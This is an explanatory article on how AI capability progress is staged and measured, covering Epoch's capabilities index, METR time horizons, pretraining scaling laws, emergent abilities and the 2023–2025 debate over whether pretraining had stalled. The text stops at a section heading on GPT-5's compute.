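# Stages of AI capability progress and the speed of capability gains

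## What a stage of AI progress is, and how speed is measured

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further so that it can answer questions, write programs or operate a computer. These models' abilities have grown fast since 2018, and researchers and commentators often describe that growth as a sequence of stages, each named for what drove the gains at the time: larger training runs, then training that taught models to reason at length, then training on long tasks, and perhaps, by late 2026, AI's own help with AI research. This account matters to anyone trying to predict when the next leap will come and how large it will be. Its accuracy depends on how one defines a stage and measures progress.

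### How developers buy capability

Developers use money, chips and researchers' time to make models more capable in several ways. In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest part of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of data. Developers get more out of pretraining by building a bigger model, gathering more text and using more compute, meaning more arithmetic on more chips. Post-training is all the training that follows. In it, the model learns from examples people have written, from people's judgements of which answer is better, and through reinforcement learning, in which it makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

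Reasoning training is a kind of reinforcement learning that uses problems with checkable answers, such as a sum with a known solution or a program that can be tested. It teaches the model to write out long reasoning before it answers. That reasoning uses inference compute, the computation used to answer rather than to train the model. Developers can also increase inference compute for an existing model, for instance by running it several times and picking the best attempt. Finally, better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute. Researchers often express this gain as effective compute. For example, a recipe that matches an older model with a tenth of the computation multiplies effective compute by ten.

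A stage is a period in which one of these ways of using compute and research effort accounts for most of the capability gains. Because stages are defined by what causes the gains, a chart of the speed of progress is not enough to identify them. Progress may continue at the same speed when a new method replaces one whose gains are slowing, and it may speed up without a new stage if developers triple their spending on the same method. Showing that a new stage has begun therefore requires a dated change in what developers did and some reason to credit the gains to that change.

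It is hard to attribute a change in the speed of AI progress to a single cause. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, compared models with and without reasoning training in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It acknowledges that the split is not clean, because developers scaled up inference compute, relied more on reinforcement learning and began to release models that write out their reasoning, all within the same few months of 2024. That year's data can show when the trend changed, but not which of these developments caused it.

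### A one-off jump and a change of slope

A chart of progress can change in different ways, such as a one-off jump or a change of slope, and a forecaster needs to know which has occurred. Suppose an index of capability starts at 100 and rises by 6 points a year, reaching 112 after two years. If developers then find a trick that adds 8 points at once, and the index goes on rising by 6 points a year, that is a one-off jump, which raises the level but not the later rate. If the index instead starts rising by 14 points a year without a sudden gain, that is a change of slope.

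At the end of year three the index is 126 in both cases. A year later it is 132 after the jump and 140 after the change of slope, and by the end of year six the two values are 144 and 168. Someone who checks the index once a year cannot tell the cases apart at the end of year three, when a forecast would be most useful. The rates are realistic, since Epoch AI estimated 6 points a year for models without reasoning training and 14 for the best reasoning models. The two kinds of change can also happen together, as Epoch thinks they did in 2024. For a quantity that grows by doubling, a one-off jump is a single extra multiplication, and a change of slope is a shorter doubling time.

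### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most measurement of AI starts from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark saturates within one to three years, after which new models all score near the top and the test can no longer show which is better. Tracking progress for longer than that requires linking old tests to new ones.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did so with a method from educational testing, item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch's index, the ECI, grew out of that work. It gives every model an ability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α (psychometricians call the slope "discrimination"). The expected score is then

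score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the logistic curve, an S-shape that runs from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the model scores 50%. The score approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and 0% as ability falls below it, and α sets how steeply the score changes. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares a benchmark to a measuring instrument. Difficulty is the ability at which the instrument is most sensitive, and slope determines how wide a range of abilities it can detect.

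A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce the recorded scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible model-and-benchmark pairs were empty. Two models that were never scored on the same benchmark can still be placed on one scale if other models were scored on the benchmarks of both. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so when the index rises in a nearly straight line over time, that is a finding and not an assumption built into the method.

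Researchers have to choose the zero point and unit of the ability scale. Adding 50 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling all abilities and difficulties and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by tying it to an old benchmark, WinoGrande, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch now sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 is at 150.

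A gap of 10 points is thus half the distance between those two models. The same gap changes test scores by different amounts on different benchmarks, because benchmarks differ in slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, where models write machine-learning code for unusual datasets, the slope is a shallow 0.08, and a rise from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 39% to 59%. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, the same rise lifts it from 25% to 72%. The 10-point rise multiplies the odds of success by a little over 2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI.

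A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which relies on images.

### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in a unit that needs less introduction: time. Its staff assemble tasks, mostly in software, with outcomes they can check. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock, which gives each task a length. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds. Success generally falls as the human time rises, and METR fits a logistic curve to that decline. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, writes the curve as

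chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the time people need for the task and h is the time horizon. At t = h the chance is 50%, so h is the length of task that the model completes half the time. The shape is the same as the ECI's, with one real advantage: METR measures the difficulty of each task with a stopwatch, where Epoch has to infer it.

A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and α = 1 would, by the formula, have a 50% chance on a two-hour task, 80% on a 30-minute task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes. If α were 2, the curve would fall more steeply and the 80% horizon would be 60 minutes, with the 50% horizon still at 120. METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off one fitted curve. The minutes are always the time humans need for a task, so a two-hour horizon does not measure how long the model itself worked.

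Better results on short tasks can lower a model's horizon. Lewis points out that if one edits the data so that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of early 2026, passes every short task it had failed, its 50% horizon drops by about a quarter. This happens because one curve is fitted to all the tasks, and without the short failures the best-fitting curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Horizons also depend on who is timed doing the tasks. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than the people it had hired when both did tasks taken from maintaining METR's code. Timing faster people would shorten every horizon. If it shortened them all by the same factor, though, the doubling time, the months it takes the horizon to double, would not change, which is one reason to trust the trend in horizons more than any single horizon.

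### Whether capability has a natural scale

Over the same years, the ECI seems to rise steadily while the time horizon seems to grow explosively. The table shows a hypothetical series of models whose ability rises in equal steps. Their time horizon doubles with every 5 ECI points, roughly the rate Epoch AI observed when it launched the index, and their test scores are for a benchmark with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope.

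| Ability on the index | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 minute | under 1% |
| 130 | 4 minutes | 4% |
| 140 | 16 minutes | 25% |
| 150 | 64 minutes | 72% |
| 160 | about 4 hours | 95% |
| 170 | about 17 hours | 99% |

All three columns describe the same history. The left column is linear and the middle one is exponential. The right-hand column looks like a step, staying near zero before rising sharply and then levelling off. A newspaper might report that plateau as AI progress stalling.

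Lewis, who wrote his essay as a contractor for the research group Forethought, argues that there is no good reason to treat any of these columns as the true measure of progress. To say that progress is speeding up, one needs an interval scale, on which a step of one unit means the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does. Benchmarks reliably show only which of two models is better. Treating the time horizon itself as the amount of capability leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so the gain from this one version change would exceed all progress in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same gain is about 1.3 doublings, which is large but not different in kind from earlier gains.

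Epoch says that, in theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on its scale, but that other things people care about need not move in line with it. Lewis replies that the spacing is even by stipulation, as it is for IQ. Under the logistic curve, the distance from 27% to 50% is one unit and from 50% to 88% is two, but nothing in the data requires that curve. He notes that a clipped straight line fits Epoch's scores just as well (an R², the share of variation explained, of 0.868 against 0.864). He also says that swapping curves would barely change the overall picture, so this part of the objection, though correct, matters little.

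His more serious complaint is that designers aim benchmarks at what current models can nearly do, because a test that everyone passes or everyone fails is no use to them. The tests therefore change as the models do. Suppose a model's reliability on one simple step rises from 90% to 95%. Its score rises by 5 points on a benchmark of single steps, but from 35% to 60% on a benchmark whose tasks each chain ten such steps. If designers move from short tests to long ones while models improve at an even pace, raw scores will seem to accelerate.

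Item response theory corrects for this through the slope α, but it assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, which Lewis doubts. He finds that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about one and a half times as steep as earlier ones, and that many of them test mathematics and coding, where reasoning models excel. METR's suite similarly combines short, simple tasks with longer ones. So the speed-up that Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates to April 2024, and the similar one in METR's data, might both be caused by the tests. Lewis rightly calls this evidence far from conclusive, because even if the slopes steepened as he describes, the statistics could have accounted for the change correctly.

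An example from economics suggests that the worry matters in practice. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index for AI services that adjusts for model quality, which Zhu estimated from benchmark scores by a similar method. Zhu then removed the benchmarks suspected of contamination, meaning that their questions may have leaked into training data. This hardly changed the ranking of models (it matched the old one at 0.998), but it changed the distances between them enough to shift the estimated change in prices by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a headline fall of 0.73.

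Forecasters can probably still measure speed without knowing whether going from 140 to 150 is "really" the same amount of progress as going from 150 to 160. It is enough if the index moves regularly and its points convert into something they can check. Ho and colleagues tested such a conversion by fitting a line from ability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both figures. They validated it on the rest, with an R² of 0.85. This evidence is limited because both measures rely on coding and similar tests, but it does mean that a point on the index has had a fairly stable meaning in hours of human work. Claims about ratios, such as one model being "twice as capable" as another, have no such support.

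Some would rather replace benchmarks altogether with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (lower is better). According to Lebanon24's *مقياس جديد قد يضع حدوداً لسباق الذكاء الاصطناعي*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed it as a common yardstick on which companies could agree limits. By his figures, GPT-4 scored around 0.91, and strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once values fell below 0.8. These numbers must be log-losses, the logarithm of perplexity, because perplexity itself cannot be below 1. Unlike a benchmark score, perplexity doesn't depend on how hard someone makes the exam. Lewis responds that it resembles reaction time in people, which has a solid unit and correlates with intelligence, but halving it does not make anyone twice as clever.

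### Refits, and scores that change after the fact

Epoch estimates all abilities together and refits the whole index when new models or results come in, so a model's score can change without the model being retested. These changes are usually small, but a larger one came when Epoch changed its method, on 4 November 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its publications. Barry (2026), writing with Emilia Álvarez in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-justified uncertainty as a main reason for the change. The old method looked for the single set of values with the smallest squared errors. The Bayesian method starts from wide ranges of possible values, narrows them using the benchmark scores, and reports an average and a 90% interval for each model. The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition.

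GPT-4 scored about 126 in Epoch's September 2026 table and about 122 in the November table, after the change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in both, so the gap between the two models grew from roughly 4 points to roughly 8. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, so the implied pace over those fifteen months doubled from about 3 points a year to more than 6, though neither model had changed. Charting scores from different editions together is therefore misleading. For example, combining GPT-4's September score with later models' November scores makes early progress look too slow and the later speed-up too sharp.

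Tim H (2026) objected to the new method on 17 November in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Epoch describes the scatter of scores with a beta distribution, which cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so it resets perfect scores to 0.999. That choice could matter a good deal, because on the logistic curve a score of 0.999 is 6.9 units above the halfway mark and a score of 0.99 is only 4.6 above it. The models with perfect scores on old benchmarks tend to be the newest ones, whose position on the index people most want to know.

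## 2018 to early 2023: larger pretraining runs

In the first stage, developers gained capability mainly by making pretraining runs bigger. In 2018, OpenAI released GPT-1, a 12-layer version of the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all later language models. Google's BERT, another transformer, did well the same year, and the textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes the "gold rush" towards ever larger models that followed. GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion.

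*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, calls GPT-3 functionally similar to GPT-2. The main difference was scale. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text and GPT-3 on 570. Yet GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few worked examples in its prompt, an ability called few-shot learning. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability.

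*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, gives better evidence that size was responsible. OpenAI trained eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. Average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose with size, and fastest when the prompt included examples. People at the workshop found it remarkable that such abilities came from scale alone, and several expected the trend to hold for much larger models.

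### The first scaling laws

Developers track pretraining by its loss, which is the average of −ln(p) over all tokens in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%. Lower is better, but the loss can't reach zero because human writing isn't perfectly predictable.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss depends on scale. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text, and they also varied the models' shape, the length of text a model sees at once, and the number of tokens per training step. Shape hardly mattered. With the parameter count fixed, they could change the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 and the loss barely moved. Scale mattered a great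 deal, and in a very regular way:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, and C the compute in petaflop-days (one is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations). Each formula applies when the other factors are not limiting performance. The exponents are small, so returns diminish quickly. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. Using ten times the compute lowers it by 11%, and using a hundred times the compute lowers it by 21%.

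These returns look poor, but they are dependable. The compute formula held over eight orders of magnitude, so a developer could train a series of small, cheap models, fit a line to their losses, and estimate what an expensive run would achieve. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that companies could make massive investments with relative confidence in the results because of this predictability. No other method of improving models was comparably predictable at the time.

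A developer with a fixed budget still has to choose between a bigger model and more text. The rule of thumb for compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

because running the model forward over one token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most new compute should go into size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. Ten times the compute would then buy a model about five times larger and not quite twice as much text. Developers followed the advice. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and a joint Microsoft and Nvidia model had 530 billion, and both trained on roughly the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3.

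Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their formulas contradicted each other. If training data grows with compute as slowly as they recommended, the data formula eventually predicts a higher loss than the compute formula does. They estimated that this happens at a loss of 1.7 and around 10⁴ petaflop-days, which is less than three times the compute GPT-3 later used. They warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way, and wondered whether this point marked the best that transformers could do.

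### The correction: less model, more text

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the advice itself was wrong. At DeepMind they trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split of a budget in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths each and recorded which size reached the lowest loss at every level of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size within each, which produced a valley in the loss with the best size at the bottom. Finally, they fitted a formula to the results:

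L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the loss added when the model is too small, and the last is the loss added when there is too little training text. The three methods estimated that the best model size N grows as compute C to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so doubling the model's size calls for about twice as many training tokens.

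The earlier result was wrong partly because of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule of the same length for all their models, and a model that stops partway through a long schedule has a worse loss than one whose schedule matches its run. This made short runs look less effective than they were, and so pushed their recommendation towards larger models trained on less text. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best split of compute between model size and training text shifts slightly as models grow. When Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model according to each recommendation on a budget of 10²¹ operations, the smaller model trained on more text performed better.

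GPT-3 shows what the correction is worth. Its compute was

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

which is fewer than two tokens per parameter. The best combinations that Hoffmann and colleagues list work out at about 20. Setting D = 20N turns the compute formula into C = 120N², so the same budget buys a model of √(3.15 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 51 billion parameters, trained on about 1 trillion tokens.

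Under the fitted formula, GPT-3's loss is 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00, and the 51-billion-parameter model's is 1.69 + 0.09 + 0.18 = 1.96. Most of GPT-3's avoidable loss came from the shortage of text. Even an infinitely large model would reach only 1.94 if trained on 300 billion tokens. A model with about 32 billion parameters, trained on 640 billion tokens, would match GPT-3's loss with about 40% of its compute, so the better recipe was equivalent to having about 2.5 times as much compute. These figures are rough because the formula comes from much smaller models and DeepMind's own text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the data, also disputes the narrow confidence intervals around the fit.

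DeepMind also tested the idea at full scale with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects where guessing earns 25%, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. The comparison also relied on a single pair of large runs, which differed slightly in training method as well as in model size and amount of training text. Still, Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on nearly everything DeepMind measured, and I'd guess few results of the period changed developers' practice as much.

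Training on twenty tokens per parameter is the cheapest way to reach a given loss, but developers also pay each time someone uses the model, and a smaller model costs less to run. Many later developers therefore trained smaller models on far more text than that ratio calls for.

### What a GPT number was worth

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after the longest gap in the series up to then, and has never published its size or training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training took a few times 10²¹ operations for GPT-2, about 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. By these estimates, compute grew very roughly 100-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and about 65-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. People in the field adopted the rule of thumb that each whole GPT number meant around 100 times more compute.

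The rule fitted the history only loosely, and it counted only raw operations. If OpenAI divided GPT-4's training compute better between model size and the amount of training text, effective compute grew more than raw compute did. The EU's AI Act also relies on raw compute, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Caputo attributes that threshold to the same belief in pretraining scale.

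### Smooth loss, sudden abilities

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a formula predicting that a hundredfold increase in training compute reduces a language model's loss by about a fifth. The size of that reduction doesn't show whether the new model can add four-digit numbers. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth gains in loss might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities. It defined these as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations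 (13 billion parameters). Scores for Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, rising at about 10²³ operations. On MMLU, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing.

A model's failure at a task doesn't show that larger models will fail too. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 performed at chance on it, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same basic kind with 540 billion parameters, using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. PaLM scored above chance without the architectural change that OpenAI's researchers had proposed.

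Some techniques also started working only with enough training compute. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Wei and colleagues expected better data or training to lower such thresholds.

### The argument that emergence is a mirage

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that emergent abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how they are scored. If an answer is L tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the score is about p^L. This treats the tokens as independent, which the paper acknowledges is an approximation. A smooth rise in p can look like a sudden jump in ability under this scoring.

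Take a hypothetical family of models whose loss on five-digit answers halves with every tenfold increase in size:

| Parameters | Loss per digit | Chance a digit is right | Chance all five are right | Average wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.0 | 14% | 0.005% | 4.3 |
| 1 billion | 1.0 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 0.5 | 61% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 100 billion | 0.25 | 78% | 29% | 1.1 |
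| 1 trillion | 0.125 | 88% | 54% | 0.6 |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily from the start, while the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the early progress even harder to see. On 100 questions, the 1-billion-parameter model would score exactly zero about half the time, and a reader would conclude that it can't do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They collected answers from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Ability seemed to appear suddenly when they scored the answers by exact match, but improved gradually when they scored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens need changing. With more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, they found that more than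 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and all-or-nothing multiple choice. They also deliberately produced apparent emergence in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

This is strong evidence against the idea that models generally change abruptly inside, but weaker evidence that their abilities are predictable. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the scores stayed flat, but this didn't let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise sharply. The choice of a metric that gives partial credit is also disputable. If a sum comes to 9,724, an answer of 1,724 has only one wrong digit, but it is useless to anyone who needed the sum. For many practical purposes the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, and on that score the ability does arrive quickly.

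### What later work found

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared them by loss. Models with equal loss performed about equally well on 12 test sets, whatever their size. This explains how more training tokens and cleaner data let Meta's LLaMA-13B beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute.

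On eight of the 12 test sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, and a set of school maths problems in two languages), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Du and colleagues also scored MMLU and its Chinese equivalent with continuous metrics, including the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the threshold remained. The Brier score, which measures squared error in those probabilities, did improve somewhat before the threshold, but they argue that this need not mean the model was getting better at the task. The value of 2.2 depends on their text and how they tokenized it, so other models won't necessarily share it.

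*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt shifts in several continuous measures at once, such as the variety of words a model produces. The models were small, and a change in vocabulary is very different from a new ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal workings during training. According to the review, it is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's mechanisms.

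Forecasters can often detect an ability before the headline score moves by tracking a continuous score on a large enough test. This can fail on tasks like those four, where a model just above the threshold and one far above it can both score at about chance.

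## 2023 to 2024: the dispute over whether pretraining had stalled

For about two years after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, nobody released a model clearly trained with ten times its compute. Every model OpenAI released in that time was smaller than GPT-4, according to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. The best scores also hardly moved at first. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, GPT-4 scores 126.2, and Claude 3 Opus, which took the record almost a year later, scores 126.5. By late 2024, commentators were saying that AI had hit a wall.

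People who said pretraining had stalled could have meant that bigger pretraining runs no longer produced better models, or only that developers had stopped paying for bigger runs. Progress would look flat on a chart in either case. New data centres would not help in the first case, but in the second, gains should return once developers could afford bigger runs again.

### Disappointing runs and a finite stock of text

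Late in 2024, news organisations reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all disappointed with their latest big pretraining runs. Caputo, writing soon afterwards, took this as a sign of diminishing returns, though he noted that people disagreed. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and longtime advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. That December he told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as we know it would end. None of the companies published loss figures for these runs, so outsiders could not tell whether the models had fallen short of the scaling laws or only of people's expectations.

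Sutskever blamed the supply of text. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues had estimated the world's stock at around 300 trillion tokens, about 20 times the 15 trillion or so that Caputo estimated leading models used. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training text should grow with the square root of compute, so 20 times the text is enough for 400 times the compute. Epoch AI finds that training compute grows about fivefold a year, and at that pace the text would last a little under four years.

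In theory, the limit on training text was still some way off in 2024, yet companies were apparently already having trouble. Some commentators suspected that the problem was the quality of the text. If good writing is only a small part of the stock, a bigger model may lower its loss by memorising arbitrary facts from the rest, without getting better at reasoning. This is plausible, but only the companies had the evidence to settle it.

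GPT-4.5 then seemed to confirm the view that pretraining had stalled. OpenAI released it on 27 February 2025 and called it the company's largest and most knowledgeable model yet (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's chief system architect, quoted by Lockwood in *GPT 4.5*, said that the team was aiming for another tenfold jump in compute and had to train across several clusters because no single cluster was big enough. The model was priced at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which were 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's prices. On Epoch's index it scores 137.6, below both o3-mini (141.5), a reasoning model that cost a fiftieth as much, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.8), which Anthropic had released three days before GPT-4.5. A month and a half after the release, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.5.

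### GPT-4.5 against the trend

Those two rivals had reasoning training, so their lead shows that another use of compute produced larger gains, but not whether scaling pretraining still worked. To isolate the effect of scale, tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 family, which included eight text-only models that differed in little else. They had 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and were all released within eight months of 2024. He fitted the relationship between their pretraining compute and their benchmark scores, then extended it to GPT-4.5, which he assumed had used ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the fitted line. He got much the same result by starting from GPT-4's scores and adding the gain expected from two years of growth in effective compute, assuming that better algorithms quadrupled it each year.

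This is decent evidence that the returns to scale had not collapsed, but it extrapolates a long way from one company's models. A reader of tmychow's essay pointed out that post-training also improved between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which would raise GPT-4.5's scores regardless of scale, and that nobody could separate the two effects without access to the models as they were right after pretraining.

Expectations also contributed to the disappointment. People were used to a hundredfold increase in compute with each whole GPT number, but GPT-4.5 was a tenfold increase, which lowers loss by about 11% under the formula of Kaplan and colleagues. Several updates to GPT-4 had come out in between, so buyers compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o rather than with the GPT-4 of 2023. The gain over that older model is large, at 11.4 points on Epoch's index, which is more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet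 and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 is also the last record-holder in Epoch's series of models without reasoning training.

However, OpenAI's own GPT-4.1 scored 137.5 less than seven weeks after GPT-4.5 came out. In July 2025, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2, which scores 140.6, and Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scores 139.0. Neither is a reasoning model in the usual sense, but Epoch leaves both out of the series. A commenter on the forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5 used. So scaling up pretraining still produced roughly the gains the trend predicted, but by the middle of 2025 it took far more compute than other ways of reaching similar scores.

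### Why developers paused

Chip supply was part of the reason. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI calculated that a training run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would need around 800,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for months. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, the H100's predecessor, for 90 to 100 days, and the H100 is about three times as good. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips of all kinds at the start of 2025. Even a run of 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times GPT-4's compute, would have used around half of them for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible".

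The starting figure for GPT-4 comes from leaks, but tmychow arrives at it in two ways. An A100 can do 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 25,000 of them running for 90 days at a third of full speed do about 2 × 10²⁵. The other route uses the model's reported size and text. GPT-4 is reportedly a sparse model, in which only some of the parameters are active for any one token, and with 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens the compute is

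6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations

A company that wants to release a model 100 times larger every two years has to expand its computing capacity tenfold each year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's fleet at the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, or roughly fourfold growth a year. That is very fast for any industry, but too slow to sustain the earlier pace of scaling. The forum essay *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* had predicted such a slowdown, citing land, energy and construction time.

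"Shortage" is slightly misleading, however. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. OpenAI could have done a larger training run by cancelling experiments, but it judged the experiments more valuable.

A large model also has to be served to customers at a tolerable speed. To produce each token, the chips read the model's active parameters from memory, and if the model is too big for one group of linked chips, the computation passes through several groups in turn, with a delay at each. Nesov (2026) estimates in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that this limited models to about 1.3 trillion total parameters on the H100 servers of 2023, 1.1 trillion on their 2024 replacements, and 27 trillion on the much larger linked racks that Nvidia sold from 2025.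 These are a forum writer's calculations, based on an assumed minimum speed. If they are roughly right, a much larger model would have been very slow to use in 2023 and 2024, whatever its quality.

Meanwhile, developers had found cheaper ways to improve their models. Judging by their prices and speeds, GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet were 4 to 8 times smaller than GPT-4. Both performed as well as GPT-4 or better. tmychow credits better data in the final phase of pretraining, as well as training on instructions written by other models and on the preferences of people and AIs. Reasoning training, which arrived in September 2024, was an even cheaper way to improve models.

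### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

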